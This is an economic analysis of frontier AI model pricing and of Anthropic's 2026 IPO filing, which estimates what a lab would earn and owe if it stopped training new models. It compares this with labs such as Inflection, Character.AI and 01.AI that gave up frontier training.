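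At the frontier, lower prices mostly came with new versions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 for input and $50 for output. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that was twice the price of its Opus models but less than half the price of Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted model. In September, Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 at the same list price. Forlini reports in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that Fable 5.2 came out in November at 20 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at the same price as Fable.

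| Model | Date of price, 2026 | Input | Output | Reused input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |

All prices are per million tokens. The last column applies when a model rereads text it has already processed, as agents do constantly during long jobs. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut this price by 75 percent with Fable 5.1 and left its main prices unchanged. A job in which an agent rereads a million tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1.50 on GPT-6 Astra, $0.80 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.60 on Fable 5.2. Two labs can therefore charge the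 same headline prices while the cost of a job differs by a quarter.

A lab that froze a model like Fable 5 in June would have faced two better models by November, both with main prices 20 percent lower. Price seems to influence which of two similar models customers choose. Forlini cites reporting that OpenAI's coding product, Codex, had gained ground on Anthropic's Claude Code because it was cheaper. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other.

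The finding that price cuts explain almost none of the lost share may therefore be going out of date. It comes from 28 frontier versions that had been on sale for a year by October 2026, so the summer's cuts affected only the last months of their first year. Zhang and colleagues found that price changes on OpenRouter became four times as frequent between 2024 and 2026 among models whose developers set their own prices. However, many of these changes were increases. The price of DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by about 75 percent in June 2026, then rose 3.6-fold at the end of August to only about 10 percent below its level before the cut.

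### Sending easy work to cheap models

A buyer can use both the best model and cheaper ones, with software that sends each request to the least expensive model that can handle it, a practice called routing. If a company moves 80 percent of its tokens from a frontier lab's model to a rival's that costs a fifth as much per token, its bill falls by 64 percent.

Anthropic itself sells a setup in which a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable only when it gets stuck, according to Franzen. An engineer at the software company Datadog compared Fable to an incident commander that sends faster models to gather information. Anthropic chose that testimonial for its launch, so it shows that customers can work this way, but not how many do. For most coding and office work, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable.

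Routing, in which a customer sends hard requests to the best model and easy ones to the cheapest, would be especially hard on a lab that stopped training larger models. If each customer used only one model, a frozen model might survive for a while as a reasonable compromise between quality and price, but customers who route don't need to compromise. The frozen model would soon stop being the best, and it could become the cheapest only if its owner cut the price very deeply.

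### Holding a price for a year

The size of the necessary price cut depends on what buyers want. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and stops improving its model, while rivals' price for equal capability falls by 70 percent over the year. A buyer who cares only about capability per dollar can then get the same thing for $3, so the lab must match that price to keep the buyer. At the same rate of decline, the matching price would be about $5.50 after six months and $0.90 after two years. At $3, the lab must sell more than three times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

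Most buyers on OpenRouter seem to want more than that. The demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimated can give the price at which a frozen lab would keep its share of tokens while everyone else's models improve for a year. If λ (lambda) is buyers' sensitivity to price, then

required price cut, in log points = θ × growth of the frontier ÷ λ.

With θ at 2.74 and the frontier growing by 1.03 standard deviations a year, the numerator is 2.82. The economists couldn't estimate λ precisely, and their methods give values from 0.69 to about 2. If λ is 2, the lab must cut its price from $10 to about $2.40. If λ is 0.69, the price must fall to $0.17, because buyers who care that little about price will accept an inferior model only if it is nearly free.

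The lab's own costs would also fall, but probably not as fast. A frozen model can run on new chips, which make the same computation about 30 percent cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs more, by about threefold a year, but some of that saving requires a new model, such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. If serving a million tokens cost the lab $2.50 at the start and only the chips improved, it would cost $1.75 a year later. At a price of $3, the lab would then make $1.25 per million tokens, down from $7.50.

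## Company accounts: what a lab would save and lose by stopping

A lab could survive on the shrinking income from a frozen model only if its other costs were low enough. Anthropic published its costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), Strauss and O'Reilly call the filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. The third-quarter figures, added in the amendment, are unaudited.

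Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In that half-year it made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The notes rose in value because Anthropic did, so the operating loss is the better guide to what it costs to train and sell models.

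### Which computing costs are which

Press reports give different figures for Anthropic's computing bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, a total of $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts all computing and infrastructure at $8.945 billion.

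The $9.7 billion therefore can't be computing alone. A company can sort its expenses by what it bought, such as chips or labour, or by what the purchase was for, such as serving customers or research. The two reports seem to have sorted them differently. If $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion went on serving customers, about $6.5 billion remains. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists another $3.15 billion for personnel, which brings the total to about $9.65 billion, close to Kahn's $9.7 billion. So Kahn's figure is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. The match may be partly luck, since some of the personnel spending must have been on sales or legal staff.

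That leaves $6.5 billion as the best available estimate of research computing. It could be too high, because it includes any computing Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude. It could also be too low, if some of the $2.4 billion paid for things other than computing.

Anthropic's serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion leave an inference margin of 85 percent. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The lab in Amodei's stylised example had a margin of 75 percent. Kahn reports that Anthropic's serving costs grew 135 percent in a year, which implies they were about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. On those numbers, the margin was about 12 percent a year earlier. Some of the increase might reflect a change in how Anthropic divides its computing costs between serving customers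 and research.

The filing also reports a ratio that Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by its entire computing bill. It was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Sacra points out that the bill covers more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin.

### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

In Amodei's example, each model was profitable, but the company lost money because it was already paying for a larger successor. Anthropic's accounts provide real figures for a rough version of that comparison.

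The models that Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 brought in $13.9 billion after serving costs. It had developed most of them with computing it bought earlier. In the second half of 2025 it spent about $5 billion on all computing, an estimate based on Sacra's nine-month total and the fourth-quarter ratio of sales to computing in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Even if all of that went into the models it was selling six months later, they brought in almost three times as much.

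But Anthropic also spent $8.0 billion in the half-year on staff, marketing, partners and other non-computing costs. Subtracting those costs and the earlier $5 billion leaves a profit of about $0.9 billion. If the $5 billion is replaced with the $6.5 billion that Anthropic was spending on its next models, the result is the reported loss of $0.7 billion. So the models did seem to earn more than they cost, though by much less than an 85 percent margin suggests.

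Anthropic's spending on computing then rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Revenue was $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons: $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion while still paying for research.

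### How soon a model must earn back its cost

Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for a single model version to repay what it cost to develop. A version has to earn its money early because it loses market share so quickly. They therefore measure its revenue four weeks after its first sales and express that as an annual rate. They then add up what a typical frontier version earns over its life, discounting later revenue by 10 percent a year. The total, M, is in years of revenue at that early rate. A version repays its cost if

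inference margin × M × early annualised revenue ≥ development cost.

M depends on how fast the market grows, because growth offsets part of the lost share. The table shows how much early annualised revenue a version needs for each dollar of development cost. Zhang and colleagues assumed a 60 percent margin, and the last column uses Anthropic's 85 percent instead.

| Growth of the market in a year | M, in years | Needed at a 60% margin | Needed at an 85% margin |
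|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.20 | $2.90 |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $3.10 | $2.20 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $2.60 | $1.80 |
| Twelvefold, as on OpenRouter | 1.20 | $1.40 | $1.00 |

The middle two rows are close to the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. At those growth rates and a 60 percent margin, a model that cost $1 billion must reach sales of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year within about a month of launch to earn back its cost. The required sales may be even higher. When the economists divided each lab's reported revenue among its versions in proportion to their OpenRouter shares, the median version's total revenue equaled only 0.41 years of sales at its early rate, about the same as with no market growth.

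Anthropic seems to have met the condition comfortably in 2026. If all $6.5 billion of its first-half research computing went into new versions, those versions together needed early sales of roughly $12 billion to $15 billion a year at an 85 percent margin. If their cost includes the whole $9.7 billion research budget, they needed $18 billion to $22 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and its newer versions presumably brought in much of that.

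Much less is public about OpenAI. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion in mid-2025, so a $1 billion model would have had to bring in more than a quarter of that soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues found that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue after inference costs in 2025 was less than the value that the lab's models lost that year, even before other expenses. OpenAI's revenue covered that loss only when the researchers excluded what it spent on serving people who don't pay.

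That result depends heavily on how quickly a lab writes off its models. US government statisticians write off software that a company develops for its own use at 33 percent a year. At that rate, a $1 billion model loses $330 million of its value in the first year. At the 96 percent that Zhang and colleagues measured for model versions, it loses $960 million. Using the official rate, both labs had a surplus in 2025. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a surplus even under a test about as strict as the 96 percent rate, because its $13.9 billion of revenue after serving costs exceeded its entire research budget.

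It can also make sense for a lab to continue when one version fails to repay its cost, because labs release several versions from one pretrained model and carry their data, methods and software into the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a lab ahead of the other leaders, the lead closes at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so the lab still has half or more of it a year later. That estimate comes from labs that kept working, so a lab that stopped would probably lose its lead sooner, along with much of the benefit of the money it had already spent.

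### A year without research

Suppose Anthropic had stopped improving its models at the end of June 2026. Without the $6.5 billion of research computing, the first half of the year would have produced an operating profit of $5.9 billion, or 36 cents on every dollar of revenue. What happens to that profit over the following year depends on how quickly customers leave, and on these assumptions:

- Revenue starts at the first-half average of $16.3 billion per half-year.
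- Anthropic's share of the market falls at 2.07 log points a year, the rate estimated from OpenRouter for a lab that stops alone.
- The market either doesn't grow or triples in a year.
- Prices stay the same, and serving customers continues to cost 15 percent of revenue.
- Staff, marketing and other non-computing costs stay at $8.0 billion per half-year.
- Research computing ends immediately, and ending it costs nothing.

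It is uncertain which of the two growth rates to use. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic's revenue might keep growing exponentially, but also that demand for its coding and other products might be nearing saturation.

In the flat market, the lab's revenue falls by 2.07 log points a year. A market that triples every year grows by 1.10 log points a year, so the lab's revenue there falls by 0.97 log points a year. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

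| Period | Revenue | Serving customers | Research computing | Other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, as reported | 16.3 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −0.7 |
| The same half without research computing | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Flat market, months 1–6 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Flat market, months 7–12 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.0 | −5.0 |
| Tripling market, months 1–6 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
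| Tripling market, months 7–12 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | −1.3 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Over the year, the lab loses $4.3 billion in the flat market and makes $1.7 billion in the growing one. Its monthly profit disappears after about three months in the flat market and seven in the growing one. On these assumptions, Patel's "two months" was too pessimistic, though not by much if the market is flat.

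Starting from the second quarter alone, when sales were higher, adds about a month to both figures. Cutting other costs has a larger effect. A company that no longer trains models needs fewer researchers, and if it halved its non-computing costs on the first day, it would stay profitable for about seven months in the flat market and 15 in the growing one. But the $8.0 billion includes $2.2 billion that Anthropic paid its staff in shares, and employees of a lab in decline might well ask for cash instead.

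Some of those costs would also fall with revenue, even if the lab made no cuts. Franzen lists $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, and payments to partners may depend on sales. If all of that spending shrank in line with revenue, the flat-market loss in the second six months would be $2.5 billion instead of $5.0 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of it would shrink. Strauss and O'Reilly say that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them.

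The rate at which customers leave is the weakest assumption. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who leave at a fifth of the OpenRouter rate, the lab would collect $20.2 billion over the year even in a flat market. That is close to the $20.8 billion it would collect if the market tripled and all customers left at the OpenRouter rate.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from fees based on usage, and Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their usage or terminate their contracts with little or no notice. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of them would do more damage than the smooth decline in the calculation suggests.

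Price cuts would shorten the profitable period. If the stopped lab had to charge 20 percent less during the first six months in a flat market, and customers didn't use more as a result, its $0.6 billion profit would become a $1.4 billion loss. Anthropic was already giving up some revenue this way while still releasing new models. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), cheaper new versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

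The third quarter is also weak evidence about how customers react when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', with several unpopular Opus versions and a strong new model from OpenAI. If he is right, the quarter supports the premise that customers care about relative quality. But revenue rose by nearly half, so a few disappointing months didn't start a collapse. Saturation or a seasonal lull could also have caused the slowdown, and one quarter isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

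Anthropic, which kept training larger models, had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter alone, more than the stopped lab would collect in six months in either version of the calculation. The stopped lab would have reported better profits at first, because Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But the stopped lab's sales would have been shrinking while Anthropic's grew.

### Computing that a stopped lab would still owe

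Much of a lab's bill for research computing comes from contracts that run for years, so the assumption that it can simply stop paying is the most generous one in the calculation.

Published figures for how much Anthropic has promised to pay range from $390 billion, for four suppliers alone, to almost $900 billion. In October the company left the total blank, so reporters added up individual deals and differed on which ones to include. In November Anthropic supplied its own total, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down.

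| Total | What it includes | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $390 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft | Kahn |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from those four and other major suppliers | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | All computing commitments, as a round figure | Mowshowitz |
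| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including deals signed after September and leases that haven't begun | Anthropic |

Most of the differences come from what each total includes, and some from new or larger deals. The commitment to Google's cloud, for example, was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Even the largest total leaves out some contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

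About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in arrangements that can be terminated or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $682 billion, about three quarters of the total, is harder to get out of. Tully's count is similar, with 70 percent of the $630 billion tied up in contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

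Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. At the end of June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been trying to correct the imbalance by offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments. Those deals would help a lab that stopped, because customers would owe the minimum even if they preferred a rival's newer model.

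MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scheduled payments are $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. If Anthropic had stopped improving its models at the end of September 2026, when its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, it would collect $28.6 billion over the next year in a flat market or $43.4 billion in a tripling one, assuming the same rates of decline as before. It would need only about $4 billion to $6 billion of computing to serve its customers at its first-half serving costs. The payments due would exceed its revenue by $41 billion or $26 billion, respectively, before it paid any staff.

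Anthropic could cover that shortfall for a while. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion. By the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But scheduled payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic couldn't cancel or resell any capacity, its reserves would run out after about two years. They would last much longer at the modest losses in the earlier calculation.

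The computing that Anthropic rents at short notice is easier to give up. It cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of the computing bill. A lab that stopped research could serve its customers from long-term capacity and let the short contracts lapse. That would have turned Anthropic's operating loss of $0.6 billion for the quarter into a profit of $4.4 billion. However, Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data-centre projects come online. Each replacement reduces both the cost of continuing research and the amount the company could save by stopping.

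A lab that stopped might also sell its spare capacity. In the third quarter, short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, so a company with unused long-term capacity might have resold it at a profit. Before counting staff costs, the lab would have to recover about 63 cents on each dollar of unneeded capacity to meet the first year's payments without using its reserves if the market stayed flat, or 42 cents if the market tripled. It is unclear whether Anthropic's contracts allow resale. Strauss and O'Reilly noted in early November that the company had not yet filed its computing contracts with the big cloud companies.

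Reselling its chips would help a lab much more if it stopped alone than if all the labs stopped together. Its rivals would be obvious buyers if they were still training, but in a joint stop every lab would be trying to sell capacity that nobody needed for training, and the price would presumably fall steeply.

In the hypothetical market with two labs, both kept training at a loss because they could not reverse their spending on data centres. Anthropic's contracts also encourage it to keep training, because a lab that must pay for chips anyway saves less by stopping. For the same reason, the labs would save less by stopping together. Part of the commercial pressure to continue therefore comes from contracts that the labs chose to sign, expecting to continue.

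Anthropic's suppliers may be a greater obstacle to stopping than its shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake will choose most of the directors, and the seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trust's directors and the founders could together accept lower profits, but the company would still owe rent on its leases, including one that Franzen says requires $125.2 billion over five years. He also reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet some of its obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and threaten its access to essential resources, which presumably include the computers that serve its remaining customers.

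## Case histories: labs that fell behind or gave up frontier training

No company of Anthropic's size has given up frontier training, but several smaller ones have, including Inflection, Character.AI, 01.AI and Aleph Alpha. The changes in their users, revenue and staff afterward are the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens to a lab that stops while its rivals continue.

### A good chatbot that few people used

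Inflection began in 2022 with the aim of making a personal AI for everyone. In May 2023 it launched Pi, a free chatbot trained to be unusually sympathetic. It raised $1.3 billion that year, according to Robison (2024) in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its three founders. The South China Morning Post reported that Microsoft also agreed to pay the company $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to Inflection's technology.

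The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether the deal had removed a serious competitor and decided it had not. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Pi was about as capable and accurate as many rivals, but ranked only tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits.

| Chatbot | January 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
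| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Google Gemini | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.AI | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |

Claude moved into a higher range in March, the month Anthropic released Claude 3, so a better model may win consumers quickly. But the gain may have been small, since a chatbot could change range by going from 4.9 to 5.1 percent. Inflection also released a better model that month, and visits to its chatbot, Pi, barely grew.

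Microsoft supplied the traffic figures and had a reason to make Inflection look weak. However, the CMA also questioned other AI companies and potential customers. None of the businesses that had considered Inflection's models could name a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. Suleyman, the chief executive who left for Microsoft, had told Bloomberg that Inflection hadn't found an effective business model (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The company was therefore in trouble before it gave up frontier training.

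Afterwards, Inflection tried to get rid of computing capacity it no longer needed and asked its supplier CoreWeave for a partial refund. In August 2024 it announced a cap on how many messages people could send to Pi. Sean White, the new chief executive, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that hundreds of people were paying to build on its models by March 2025. Some customers in regulated industries, including a wealth-management firm that couldn't let its data leave its network, wanted to run the models on their own machines.

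White said Inflection was still training models larger than its previous ones, but would not join a race to build systems with 500,000 chips. Pi was free, so Inflection had no subscription revenue from its users to lose. The case is therefore poor evidence about how quickly paying customers leave.

### Character.AI and other companies' models

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and some of its researchers, and licensed the company's technology, in a $2.7 billion deal. Most of the staff stayed, according to The Decoder. The company said it would use other developers' models more and put more effort into refining them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", as EM360Tech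 reported. By 2025 the company relied heavily on open-weight models such as those from DeepSeek and Meta, according to Futurism.

A year after the deal, the app still had 20 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*, and Sacra estimated its revenue at $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau, reported that executives were discussing a sale but also talking to investors about a valuation of more than $1 billion. By August 2026 monthly revenue had roughly doubled to $5.3 million, including $2.8 million from subscriptions, up from $0.6 million in January 2024.

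Even so, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) takes these revenue figures from a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, who also put its operating loss at $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026). The app had 12 million monthly users, according to the declaration, so each user brought in about 44 cents a month and cost about 58 cents in computing alone. The average active user spent two hours a day on the app, and most users paid nothing.

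Giving up frontier training did not remove the cost of serving users. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but a lab with many free users, such as OpenAI, would still have to pay for all of those users' conversations after it stopped training.

Character.AI had several other problems. Families sued it over teenagers who had killed or harmed themselves, and its chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also cites high development costs. From October 2025, Character.AI gradually shut under-18s out of open-ended chats. That probably explains more of its fall from 20 million users to 12 million than the quality of its models does, although the argument also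 predicts such a fall for a company that stops training.

The company's value to buyers fell sharply. Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence, the founders and some researchers. Two years later, Disney offered $20 million for another non-exclusive licence, having already hired the chief executive and, according to 杨, about 65 technical staff. None of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole business. The lawsuits no doubt put many of them off, but Microsoft had shown just as little interest in Inflection's users, telling the CMA that it did not want them or a second chatbot. In both 2024 deals, the buyer was paying mostly for researchers and technology.

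### 01.AI and the rivals that kept training

01.AI's withdrawal is harder to blame on a weak model. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded the company in 2023. In October 2024, an interviewer for TMTPost (2024) described its model as "sixth in the world, first in China". Lee said then that money and chips would not be a problem for any of China's six leading start-ups with good enough people and the determination to pretrain.

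Two months later, 01.AI broke up its pretraining team. TechNode (2025) cites a report that the company had laid off the whole team and that Alibaba, one of its investors, had offered the members jobs. Lee denied selling the team, which Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* puts at around 60 people. In an interview on 7 January, published in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models. He said 01.AI would train nothing larger than the model it already had, and Alibaba would build the large models that smaller ones could learn from.

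Lee's account of the decision later changed. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* says he conceded the race after DeepSeek's open-weight releases made training uneconomical. But he gave the January interview about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's earlier, cheaper models may have influenced him, though in January he talked mainly about cost.

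01.AI no longer builds foundation models. It adapts open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, and sells them with software that lets executives search their company's data. It has about 240 employees, does half its business outside China and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. Its revenue in 2024 was a little over $14 million, about 70 percent of it from businesses, and Lee expected several times that in 2025. The company hasn't published annual results, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

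01.AI was not the only one of the six start-ups to pull back. KrASIA reported in 2024 that two of them had cut their pretraining teams, but did not name them. In March 2025 Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive as Chinese model developers (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). So far he has been wrong. Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and Moonshot all kept training. Z.AI and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. By December 2026 Moonshot had the best open-weight model in the world and was planning to list at a valuation of $30 billion, compared with the $1 billion at which investors had once valued 01.AI.

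This is as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers, because these companies started at about the same time, in the same country, and had the same difficulty buying advanced chips. The ones that kept training did better. But valuations reflect investors' expectations rather than earnings, and the start-ups that continued may have been those that could already raise the most money.

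### Losing the researchers

Inflection, Character.AI and 01.AI all lost researchers when they withdrew from frontier training. Inflection's withdrawal more or less consisted of those departures. At 01.AI, Lee said that anyone who still dreamed of artificial general intelligence was welcome to join the Alibaba-led laboratory. The CMA concluded that a development team is at the core of any business that builds AI models, because the technology can quickly become obsolete without continuing work.

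A frontier lab that stopped training alone would therefore lose more than its accounts show. Cutting research staff would keep it profitable for longer, but it would need those people to start again, and many would go to rivals that were still training. The lab would then fall behind faster and find it harder to return. If labs stopped together, they could restart more easily, since researchers would have fewer places to go.

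### Customers who don't need the best model

Some companies sell AI without having the best model, usually because they have something else that customers want. Microsoft put OpenAI's models into software that people already used, including its search engine and Office programs. Its Copilot website had no more than 5 percent of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, the same range as Pi, but that count presumably misses people who used Copilot inside other Microsoft products. Microsoft also had enough money to withstand a slow start, with revenue of $212 billion in 2023.

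Distribution can also protect a company that trains its own models. The Information reported that Meta began selling subscriptions to its chatbot in May 2026 and could offer them to people already using Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon sells access to Anthropic and OpenAI models on its cloud platform, so it earns money whichever is ahead.

Governments and regulated companies may care more about who controls a model than about its benchmark scores. Aleph Alpha, once seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI, gave up large general-purpose models to build specialised applications for businesses, according to a news report carried by Infinity Compliance. Many of its customers are public bodies in the European Union. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that those relationships were a major reason for its merger with the Canadian company Cohere, which the two companies announced in April 2026. Cohere's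 customers include banks, telecommunications companies, manufacturers and public agencies.

Fortune (2026) describes the deal as part of an effort by countries such as South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to develop "sovereign AI", systems that don't depend on American or Chinese technology. A ministry that insists on a supplier from its own country or region can't simply switch to Claude or GPT when a better version comes out. Its business is therefore much harder for rivals to win than that of the app makers on OpenRouter.

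The merger also suggests how limited that protection is. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive only about 10 percent of the combined company, so loyal public customers had not made it valuable enough to bargain as an equal. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) announced $600 million in financing from the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarkets Lidl and Kaufland. Schwarz had already invested in Aleph Alpha and will host the merged company's product on its own cloud, so its financing is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount in sales would be.

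An American frontier lab that stopped training could rely on only some of these protections. Banks that had spent months approving its model might stay for a while. Demand for a domestic supplier would help it much less, because American buyers can choose among several American labs. The same preference limits 01.AI's market. Lee has ruled out selling in the United States because buyers there are wary of Chinese software.

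These markets may also be too small to cover a frontier lab's costs. 01.AI's revenue for all of 2024 was about what Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. A company with 240 employees can support itself by selling to customers who want private, adapted models, but Anthropic would need far more revenue just to pay for its computing contracts.

### Leads that changed hands

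Labs that kept training have been able to catch up after falling behind. Google spent most of the three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 trying to catch up with OpenAI. In late 2025, its Gemini models began to outperform OpenAI's and it took some of OpenAI's consumer business, according to Axios. Google had the cash to keep training throughout, and even while it was behind, in early 2024, its chatbot was the second most visited in the UK.

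By the spring of 2026, a popular coding tool had taken Anthropic past OpenAI in revenue from businesses. OpenAI missed its own targets for revenue and users, but its total revenue in the first quarter was still nearly $6 billion, The Information reported, while Williams gives $4.7 billion for Anthropic. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and its coding product quickly closed much of the gap with Anthropic's.

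Because customers switch easily, a lab can lose its lead quickly but can also win it back. Many large buyers also prefer to have several suppliers. Executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios they were focusing on offering staff more than one model, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic worried more about a single dominant lab than about either one losing. A lab that is briefly in second place may therefore keep some business with most of its customers. To win back what it lost, though, it needs a better model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all regained ground with new models.

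Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 looks like a mild version of the same pattern, if Mowshowitz is right that weaker models were largely the cause. But he also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and those concerns are unrelated to capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out only in September, too late to have affected most of the quarter. Anthropic retook the lead in November with Fable 5.2, but it will not be clear whether the customers it had disappointed came back until it reports its fourth-quarter revenue.

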